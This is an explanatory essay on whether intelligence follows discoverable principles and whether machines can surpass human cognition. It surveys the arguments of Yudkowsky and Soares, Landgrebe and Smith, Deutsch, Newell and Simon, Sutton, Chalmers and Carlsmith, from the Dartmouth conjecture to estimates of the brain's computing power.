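# Whether intelligence follows discoverable principles, and whether machines can use them to surpass human cognition

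## What exactly is being claimed, and where do people disagree?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do mental work, such as translating a letter or planning a journey. Its practitioners and critics have disagreed since the 1950s about how far such machines can go. One side holds that intelligence is a natural phenomenon, that it follows principles people can discover and use, and that nothing limits it to the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other side holds that nobody can build a machine with superhuman general intelligence, or that nobody will. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that even a machine that matches human general intelligence is mathematically impossible.

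The dispute runs together at least five claims, and a person can accept some of them while denying others:

1. Physical processes produce human intelligence.
2. Those processes have a structure that people can describe or that a machine can learn.
3. A computer can carry out what matters in those processes.
4. There is much room above the human level.
5. People can get there with the time and resources they have.

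The claims support one another, but someone can reject one and still accept another. For example, a person could believe that human thought contains an ingredient no computer can copy, and still expect computers to outdo people by some other route. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They use the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and found its winning moves in a very different way from his.

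### The vocabulary

An algorithm is a procedure that one can follow step by step without insight, like long division. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing made this idea exact by imagining a simple device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. For each symbol the machine reads and each internal state it can be in, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter. Such a machine would be slow, but it could carry out any program that runs on a present-day computer. A problem is computable if some Turing machine can work out the answer, given enough time and memory.

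The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, holds that a Turing machine could work out anything an idealised person could work out by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a similar but much stronger principle about nature, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had to imagine a quantum computer as that machine, because an ordinary Turing machine could not meet his standard for quantum systems. Deutsch's principle applies directly to the brain because the brain is a physical system, whereas the Church-Turing thesis by itself does not.

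Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is an algorithm with a large set of adjustable numbers in it. A small one computes

g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

where x is the input written as a list of numbers, A, b and C hold the adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed function that bends the result, so that the network can represent more than straight-line relationships. Large networks stack many such layers. Programmers do not choose the values of the adjustable numbers by hand. They leave that to training, in which a program runs the network on an example, measures the error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

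A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* why it matters how those predictions are scored. Suppose one word has an 80 percent chance of coming next and another has 20 percent. If the score were the probability that the network gave to the right answer, an accurate forecast would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A forecast of 100 percent for the likelier word would average 0.8, so training would push the network toward false certainty. Developers therefore use the logarithm of the probability, which gives the best average score to a network that reports the true odds. The accurate forecast now averages about −0.50, a forecast of 90 percent averages about −0.54, and a forecast of 100 percent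 scores minus infinity the first time the other word appears.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of 2,294 software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and uses each project's own tests to check whether a machine's repair works. People disagree about how much a good score proves. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, cautions that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify conclusions about ability on other types.

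Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person, though definitions vary. A superintelligence far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is not a superintelligence because it only plays Go. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a much stricter definition, which requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

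These definitions all concern performance, and none mentions feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common, but both count as engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything as intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting the world and steering it toward some outcome. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they say they use the word for capabilities, not for the inner processes behind them.

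On this account, consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience, is separate from intelligence. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, also from the supplement, illustrates this with a sneeze. In principle, nerve signals could drive a suitably wired body without a brain through the whole convulsion, and nobody would be there to feel it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that problem-solving can likewise happen without the feeling of solving a problem, and they guess, without much confidence, that most machines smarter than people would not be conscious. Some people doubt that a machine could think effectively without humanlike experience. But Landgrebe and Smith, on the opposing side, also describe intelligence by what it does, as the brain's capacity to respond adequately, without preparation, to situations that follow no regular pattern.

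### Who denies what

Few people in the current debate dispute that physical processes produce human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim by arguing that brains are made of parts and that physicists know the laws those parts obey. The critic they cite is Lord Kelvin, a nineteenth-century founder of thermodynamics, who thought the influence of living things on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on" and included human free will in the mystery.

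People disagree much more sharply about whether intelligence has a structure we can discover. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans designed nuclear reactors with the same kind of brain they had once used to make handaxes, without a special organ for the task. They infer that some general pattern must underlie both abilities. But Landgrebe and Smith argue that a human being in its surroundings is a complex system whose behaviour depends on context and keeps changing, so no one can model it adequately.

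Deutsch's principle is the boldest defence of the claim about computation, since it covers brains along with everything else in nature. The physicist Roger Penrose is the claim's best-known critic. According to Genewein and colleagues, he proposes that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can reproduce.

Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off at or near the human level, at least if one counts large collectives of machines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where machines far outperform people, and they think trained people already come close to the limit that chance places on anyone's accuracy in areas such as election forecasting.

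People disagree partly because they compare the machine with different things. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they reject any useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Genewein and colleagues recognize that people with good enough tools could match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer, so they compare the machine with tens of thousands of experts who have only the technology of 2010. The two groups could therefore agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it has surpassed people.

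People also disagree about whether engineers can build machines that surpass human cognition. Yudkowsky and Soares believe engineers are well on their way, even without understanding what they are making, much as people lit fires long before anyone knew the chemistry of combustion. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating a system with human-level cognition demands more computation than anyone could supply. They say that whatever companies build in the short run will be "at best decoys".

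Hardly any of these sceptics appeals to a soul, so accusing them of believing in one does not answer their arguments. Landgrebe and Smith call their own position a version of strict materialism. They argue that nobody can get the right equations, parameters and starting conditions for intelligence, whether by writing them down or by training a network, so a computer has nothing adequate to run. They do not claim that the workings of a complex system would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Penrose looks to physics for what he thinks computation lacks. Van Rooij and colleagues consider the idea of cognition as computation a useful tool for their science, and object only to the belief that engineers could build real cognition.

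### "Not magic"

Yudkowsky and Soares say the brain is amazing but not magic. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* supports this view mostly with history. Vitalists long held that living things contain something beyond chemistry and physics. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler artificially made urea, a component of urine, and textbooks still present this as the first time chemistry duplicated a product of life. (Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that some historians think it played a fairly small part in the decline of vitalism.) Later generations found the mechanisms Lord Kelvin could not imagine, including the sliding fibres that contract a muscle and the DNA that directs a plant's growth from a seed.

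Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this record that the present inability to explain intelligence reflects the state of science and gives no reason to think intelligence inexplicable. They compare it to a coin that someone has tossed and hidden. Another person's uncertainty about how it landed is a fact about that person, and doesn't make the coin mysterious. They then reason that since brains are intelligent, physics permits intelligence, so engineers can probably build intelligent machines eventually.

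The slogan bears most directly on the first claim, that intelligence is physical. The historical record also supports the claims about structure and computation by analogy, since other phenomena that once looked irreducible turned out to have parts that people could understand and imitate. It does not support the claim about room above the human level, because a thing can consist entirely of ordinary parts and still be near the best that such parts allow. "Probably eventually" sets no date, so it leaves open whether the time and resources people have are enough. Yudkowsky and Soares offer separate arguments on both points. They add that their book's warning does not depend on intelligence being understandable, because a machine that nobody understands could be just as dangerous.

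### Four senses of "impossible"

People who say that superhuman machines are "impossible" can mean any of four things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

Something is logically impossible if assuming it exists leads to a contradiction. The standard example is Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. Faster hardware doesn't remove this limit, and a superintelligence would face it too.

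Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature, even if it can be described without contradiction. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. Genewein and colleagues list these limits for any future superintelligence, along with those of logic, but say they rarely settle whether a particular ability, such as curing ageing, is achievable.

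An intractable problem is one that a computer could solve in principle, but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem. On a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n takes about a thousandth of a second at size 50 and some 40,000 years at size 100. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof of intractability. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply that disputes such proofs, describes the problem they chose as finding, from samples of situations and the behaviour that goes with them, a program of limited length that picks suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance would. Intractability results often concern the hardest cases of a problem, and approximate methods may do well on the cases that come up in practice.

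Lastly, people may simply not have achieved a goal yet. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, a founding event of AI, hoped ten men could make significant progress in two months. The disappointment that followed showed that they had misjudged the difficulty, but it could not show that the goal was permanently out of reach.

Landgrebe and Smith's thesis does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. They call AGI mathematically impossible and mean that no machine will ever achieve it, but they grant that simulating a brain might be possible in principle. Their argument rests on the limits of what people can find out. Describing the full physical state of one brain would require specifying about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that act on them. Proving that brains are computable would therefore not be enough to contradict their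 thesis.

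## Do people have to understand intelligence in order to build it?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on how little anyone can learn about the brain's workings. This limit is a problem for engineers only if they need a description of intelligence to build an intelligent machine. The founders of AI assumed that engineers need one, and their first decades of work tested that assumption.

### The Dartmouth conjecture

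The idea that thought is mechanical is older than the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as reckoning, in which people add and subtract names much as they do numbers. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie went further in *Man a Machine* (1747) and treated the whole person, including the mind, as a mechanism.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, made a research programme out of it. They staked their workshop on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They also had a view about where the difficulty lay. The computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to imitate some of the brain's higher functions, they thought, but the main obstacle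 was that people did not know how to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. (Their list of topics did include networks of artificial neurons, a subject on which they reported partial results.)

A reader's comment under the blog post *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* credits the mathematician John von Neumann with saying that if someone told him precisely what a machine cannot do, he could always make a machine that does it. This depends on a precise description, which people cannot always give. They recognise a friend's face at once but cannot say how, so a programmer has nothing to write down.

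### Searching with hand-written rules

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the conjecture its most definite form in a 1975 lecture, published the next year as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975). They defined a "physical symbol system" as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into larger expressions, which it can create, change, copy and destroy. An expression stands for an object if having the expression lets the machine affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also stand for one of the machine's own processes, which the machine can then carry out. General-purpose computers come very close to this definition.

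Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show intelligence as broad as a human being's. "Necessary" means that anything with such intelligence, including a person, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could be false. They did not think there was a single "intelligence principle", and they compared their hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, which guided biologists' research but left most of biology still to be worked out.

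A symbol system, on their account, solves problems by searching. It generates candidate solutions and tests them, and its intelligence lies in generating good candidates early. Their small example is an equation of the form AX + B = CX + D. Take 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. A crude program could try one number after another, and nobody would call that intelligent. A better program compares the equation it has with the form it wants, which is X alone on the left and a number on the right, and removes the differences one at a time:

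1. The right side has an unwanted 2X. The program subtracts 2X from both sides and gets 3X + 3 = 15.
2. The left side has an unwanted 3. The program subtracts 3 from both sides and gets 3X = 12.
3. X has an unwanted multiplier. The program divides both sides by 3 and gets X = 4.

The programmer supplied all the insight by giving the program a set of operations that leave the solution unchanged and a policy of picking whichever operation reduces a difference. With that knowledge, the program never chooses a wrong operation.

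Most problems are harder. If every position in a game offers B moves, a program that looks D moves ahead faces Bᴰ possible lines of play, which soon becomes too many for any computer to search. Programmers limited the search with heuristics, rules of thumb about which branches to examine. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches where grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred, and that a master-level player may need to store something like 50,000 patterns, which are much harder to write down than three rules of algebra.

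A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the puzzle is to cover them with 31 dominoes. A program could search through arrangements more or less forever. A person may notice that the missing corners are the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Researchers acknowledged that nobody knew how to write a program that would find this way of seeing the problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that human skill rests at all on the kind of rules a program follows.

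### What Simon predicted, and what happened

Herbert Simon had expected all this to go much faster. In November 1957, he told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and he made four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon and Newell published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints its boldest passages.

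The first was that a computer would be world chess champion. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. When it came true depends on what one counts as important, but Genewein and colleagues now list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the products of current AI systems. Judged by that proof, the prediction came true nearly sixty years late.

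The third was that a computer would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value, though Simon didn't say how many critics would have to agree. He had heard from "a competent judge" that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing interesting pieces.

The fourth forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". That last phrase covers many kinds of theory. Still, Newell and Simon reported in 1975 that theories of the mind as an information processor were the leading theories in cognitive psychology, so this forecast probably came closest to coming true on time.

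The address also covered work that is hard to define precisely. Simon observed that an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words rather than numbers. He thought researchers had the elements of a theory for such problems. But computers could do little of this work until developers trained language models on enormous quantities of text.

In 1965 Simon went further, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AI forecasts. No machine could do that in 1985. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a similar list, adds a 1967 forecast by Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

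In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. He attributed much of this to the explosive growth of possibilities described above, which made methods that worked on toy problems fail on larger ones. British funding for AI shrank afterwards. Newell and Simon gave a more positive assessment in 1975, but the achievements they listed were modest. Few programs performed at expert level, and the best known of these were a checkers program and DENDRAL, which chemists used. Chess programs played at the level of competent amateurs. Programs that had to see, understand speech or steer a robot were nowhere near human performance.

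Meanwhile, American laboratories kept trying to describe intelligence explicitly. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* described the laboratory's projects as "bound together by the search for principles of intelligent behavior" and promised packaged collections of knowledge about many kinds of things.

### From writing rules to training networks

The approach that eventually took over asks much less of the programmer. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what people specify when they train a neural network. (The first author is Jamie Simon, not Herbert.) They choose an architecture, which is the network's layout, a set of data, a task in the form of a score for errors, and a learning rule. A typical learning rule is

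new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the error at old θ)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers and η sets the size of each step.

A network with a single adjustable number, θ, shows how this works. It multiplies its input by θ, and its data contain one example, in which the input 2 should give 6. The error is (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 4 × (2θ − 6). If θ starts at 1 and η = 0.05, the slope is −16, so the rule moves θ up to 1.8. The next two steps take it to 2.28 and about 2.57, and further steps bring it closer to 3, though nobody told the program to multiply by 3. Anyone can see what this program has learned by looking at θ, but that is harder with a large language model, which has billions of such numbers that all interact.

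Jamie Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about training a neural network is hidden, since a researcher can record every number at every step. The complexity of the interactions prevents understanding, and builders have got around it mostly by trial and error. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of training networks.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that this was no accident. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn from reward, looked back over seventy years and saw the same story again and again. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, it helps for a while, progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it. He gave four examples:

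- **Chess.** The program that beat Kasparov relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- **Go.** Researchers spent enormous effort on avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game. Success came twenty years after chess, from large-scale search combined with programs that learned by playing against themselves.
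- **Speech.** In a competition sponsored by an American defence agency in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them.
- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges or for standard shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for, and perform much better.

His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and two general methods, search and learning, can use as much of it as becomes available. This almost reverses the Dartmouth organisers' judgement that machine capacity was the lesser obstacle. It also goes against Newell and Simon, who in 1975 called brute-force chess a "much less promising direction" than it had once seemed. Simon had been right that a computer would win at chess, but he and Newell misjudged which kind of program would do it.

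Sutton's essay interprets history using cases he chose, and its vision example still includes some human knowledge. He says modern networks keep convolution, which means applying the same small detector at every position in an image. People supplied that idea because they knew that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right.

Genewein and colleagues add a more serious qualification, that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. They attribute breakthroughs to searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, heuristics, simplified models of the problem and quick estimates of how good a position is.

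A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ten moves ahead, five by each side, means examining about 35¹⁰ positions, or 2.8 million billion. A machine that examined 200 million positions a second would take about 160 days to choose one move. But a program can abandon a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already checked. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice, and chess programs have used it since about 1958. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to check only about 100 million positions, which takes half a second.

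So the "brute force" that won at chess also relied on a very good method for avoiding unnecessary search. Sutton could accept most of this, but he wants the machine to find such shortcuts itself. Go programs did so when they learned to judge positions from their own games, although people still had to invent the learning procedure.

### Principles of thought and principles of learning

"The principles of intelligence" can mean principles of thought or principles of learning. Principles of thought would explain how a mind gets from a question to an answer, such as which patterns a chess master notices or how a person understands a sentence. The designers of symbol systems tried to write these down. Principles of learning would explain how a system can acquire such abilities from experience. The update rule above is one, and so is the choice to apply the same detector everywhere in an image.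 A person can know enough about learning to build a capable system while knowing almost nothing about how the finished system thinks.

If the Dartmouth conjecture means that people can write a precise description of intelligence themselves, forty years of hand-built programs count heavily against it as a practical plan, at least for seeing, speaking and other everyday abilities. If it means only that such a description exists, trained networks support it for whatever those networks can do. A network is a precise description because it is a complete list of numbers and operations, although no one wrote that list or can follow it.

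The "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that any generally intelligent system would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. This is harder to judge, because nobody has analysed a large network well enough to say whether the patterns inside it stand for things in the way their definition requires. The fact that a network runs on an ordinary computer does not settle the question, because their claim was about how the intelligent system itself is organised.

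The distinction also matters for sceptics, because an argument that nobody can write down the rules of thought does not rule out training a system that finds them. Landgrebe and Smith recognise this, so they also deny that training can succeed.

Some researchers want to replace trial and error with theory. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, propose that nearly all modern AI works by finding simple structure in complicated data and storing it in compact form. They interpret the layers of a network as successive steps of compression. Jamie Simon and colleagues expect a "mechanics" of learning to emerge, and cite regularities such as scaling laws, which link a model's error to its size, data and computation. They want this theory to describe broad statistics of training, much as the physics of gases describes temperature and pressure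 without following each molecule. Even if they succeed, people might be able to predict how well a network will perform without knowing how it reaches a particular answer.

### Engines before thermodynamics

Jamie Simon and colleagues draw two comparisons from the history of engineering. Steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped prompt it. People developed aircraft through trial and error and by studying birds. Aerodynamic theory then improved aircraft and explained how birds fly. Natural selection is a more extreme case, since it produced brains without any understanding.

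People can build a working machine before they have a good theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines. But Newcomen and the Wright brothers both had partial knowledge that was relevant to what they were building. Newcomen's engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had studied in the previous century, and the Wright brothers measured the lift of some two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel before they flew. People who train neural networks today are in roughly the same position.

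The engine and the aeroplane are a biased sample, because people remember them for having worked. Alchemists also experimented for centuries without an adequate theory, and they never turned lead into gold. Past successes are therefore not enough to establish whether superhuman intelligence can be built without a theory. Trial and error also requires a way to recognise improvements. People could easily check whether an engine had drained a mine, but recognising improvements could become difficult once a machine's answers go beyond what people can judge.

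When the theory of steam engines did arrive, it set a limit on how much work any engine can get from heat and explained why nobody would ever build a perpetual motion machine. Landgrebe and Smith consider human-level AI impossible in a way analogous to perpetual motion, according to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), a press release about the first version of their book.

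### Two bad track records

People often cite Simon's forecasts to argue that AI researchers promise too much. A newer example is Elon Musk's 2020 prediction, reported in the Buffalo release, that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. Five years later, no machine had surpassed people in all areas.

People who said machines would never do something have also been wrong. In 1950 Alan Turing listed things that people claimed no machine would ever do, including learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. Machines now routinely learn from experience, and many people would say they use words properly. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess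 unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue, which had no general intelligence, beat the world chess champion in 1997. The Buffalo release acknowledges that technology sceptics have been wrong about breakthroughs such as space flight.

Tallying the two sides' correct and failed predictions would be meaningless, because a forecast with a date can be proven right or wrong, while a claim that something will never happen can only be proven wrong. Lists such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* also include only the failures, so they don't show how often forecasters are right. Cold Takes, a blog by Holden Karnofsky, describes a wide search for systematic evidence on futurists' accuracy that turned up mainly the observation that their record is hard to judge. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the narrower question of whether past hype about AI should make people discount new forecasts.

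Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so his failed predictions do at least show that expertise gives little protection against getting dates badly wrong. Conversable Economist similarly warns that experts may be so excited by advances that they understate the difficulties, but grants that the overoptimism of 1957 does not prove later optimism unfounded. Matthews (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the past decade, arguing that mainstream institutions dismissed predictions about AI that turned out to be largely right. Both lessons could be correct, since they concern different decades and methods. Simon was extrapolating from programs with hand-written rules, and their failure to scale is weak evidence about how far trained networks will improve.

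A prediction that machines will never do something is only as strong as the reason given for it. Hofstadter's reason was that chess at the highest level needs general intelligence, and his guess failed because that was false. Landgrebe and Smith's claims are bolder. In 2022 they claimed that nobody could engineer a machine to rival a crow's cognitive performance, and Smith compared the output of GPT-3, a language model of the time, to "clever parlor tricks" because it contained errors. Later models produce much better work, including the mathematics that Genewein and colleagues list. But Smith had already accepted that machines can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules, and mathematical proof is arguably such a setting. His denial was about open environments, where no fixed rules apply. He and Landgrebe base it on the mathematics of complex systems, and the record of past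 forecasts can't confirm or refute that argument.

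## If the brain is a physical system, can a computer do what it does?

The most direct answer to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. Brains exist and obey physical laws, and computers can work out what physical laws imply. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. Therefore a computer can, in principle, do what a human brain does.

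Landgrebe and Smith present a more technical version of the argument before rejecting it. In this version, the brain's state changes according to an equation of quantum mechanics, and a quantum computer can simulate this change to any desired accuracy. Both versions depend on step 2, Deutsch's principle about nature, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

### A principle about nature

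Church and Turing's own thesis covers only procedures that a person could follow, so it does not settle what brains can do. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, addressed this gap by asking what real physical systems can compute. He defined a perfect simulation by treating the physical system and the computer as sealed boxes. The simulation is perfect if, whenever both are prepared in matching ways, any measurement of what comes out gives results with the same statistics. Deutsch asked for matching statistics because quantum physics gives only the probabilities of results.

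An ordinary Turing machine can't meet this standard even for a rolling ball. The ball can be at any of infinitely many points between two marks on a ruler, and most of them have decimal expansions that never end, but the machine has to start from a finite string of symbols. It can therefore track the ball to within a millionth of a millimetre, but never exactly. This is one reason Deutsch turned to quantum computers. His quantum computer can still compute exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine.

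The shortfall probably matters little for brains, because they are warm and the random motion of their molecules has a much larger effect than very small errors. An approximate simulation would eventually diverge from what that particular brain would have done, but the brain's own behavior would also diverge if it could be started twice from almost the same state.

Deutsch did not claim to have proved his principle. He gave it the same standing as the conservation of energy, which no single experiment could refute but which physicists would abandon if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that solves problems no Turing machine can solve, and thought that whether one exists is a question for physics. (Penrose, in effect, bets that the brain is such a device.)

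### Chalmers's version needs less

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a philosopher's version that doesn't require a perfect simulation of anything:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers kept this definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost empty if any obstacle could be a defeater. If emulation turns out to be too difficult, for example, premise 2 is false, and the difficulty doesn't count as a defeater.

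Chalmers defined emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce "approximate patterns of behavior". An emulation of a doctor might word a diagnosis differently from the original, or order the tests in a different sequence, and still be practising medicine. Chalmers also stipulated that intelligence should be measured by behaviour, which lets him set aside whether the emulation would have a mind. He didn't require the machine to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some exotic physical process, engineers might build devices that use it too.

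The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Chalmers supported it partly by saying that physical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, which shows that an emulation is possible but not that people will ever be able to make one. He also extrapolated from the steady growth of biological knowledge. Even if the premise is true, he thought emulation alone would not surpass human intelligence, because a more accurate copy of a person is no cleverer than the person. Running copies faster or in large groups might surpass it.

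### A program nobody has

Landgrebe and Smith first reply that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture. They add that modern physics offers only incomplete models of nature, which, with small exceptions, suit artificial or highly idealised settings. Deutsch could accept that the principle is unproven, but this is a weak reason to reject it because every other general principle in physics is unproven too.

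Their stronger objection is that the principle guarantees only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone can write it. To run the quantum equation for a brain, a programmer would need a description of about 10²⁶ particles, which Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can obtain. Deutsch's own paper partly supports them, noting that measurement cannot in general reveal what state a quantum system is in. An ordinary computer also couldn't store the result, because a full quantum description of just 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

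So Landgrebe and Smith are right that the principle alone doesn't bring us closer to a working simulation. (They also object, as part of their argument from non-ergodicity, that a perfect copy of one brain would retrace only one path through an unpredictable world, but a person also takes only one path.) But the figure of 10²⁶ assumes that a useful simulation has to track particles.

### Which details matter?

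A programmer who knows how a pocket calculator handles digits can write a program that does the same sums without knowing where the calculator's atoms are. Brains also seem to tolerate a great deal of molecular change. A meal or a night's sleep rearranges enormous numbers of molecules in a person's brain, but the person still speaks the same language afterward.

The obvious level to simulate is the neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each of which receives signals from others at junctions called synapses. If the combined effect of these signals pushes a neuron's voltage past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre to synapses with other cells. The strength of each synapse changes with experience. If this is all that matters, a simulation needs a rule for each kind of neuron and a number or two for each synapse. That is a huge amount of information,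 but far less than 10²⁶ particles would require.

The brain's abilities may depend on more than signals passed between neurons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists other candidates, including chemicals that spread well beyond a single synapse, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and blood flow. Landgrebe and Smith think intelligent behaviour needs the whole system working together, and they cite the effect of intoxicating drugs as evidence. Drunkenness does show that chemistry matters, but a simulation might need only the concentration of alcohol and its average effect on each type of cell, rather than the position of each molecule.

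People know which level of the calculator to copy because they designed it. No one designed the brain, and experiments may not easily reveal the right level. Carlsmith describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, a simple chip that engineers understand completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

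### How much computing power?

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers written with a decimal point. His main method counts the signals passing through the brain's synapses. There are roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second in total. If working out the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the brain's tasks would require between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

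He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He stressed that these are rough calculations in an unsettled science, and that his sample of experts may have leaned towards low estimates.

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his range of estimates with the speed of a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025, performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at similar precision. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one chip now has enough raw speed to match a human brain.

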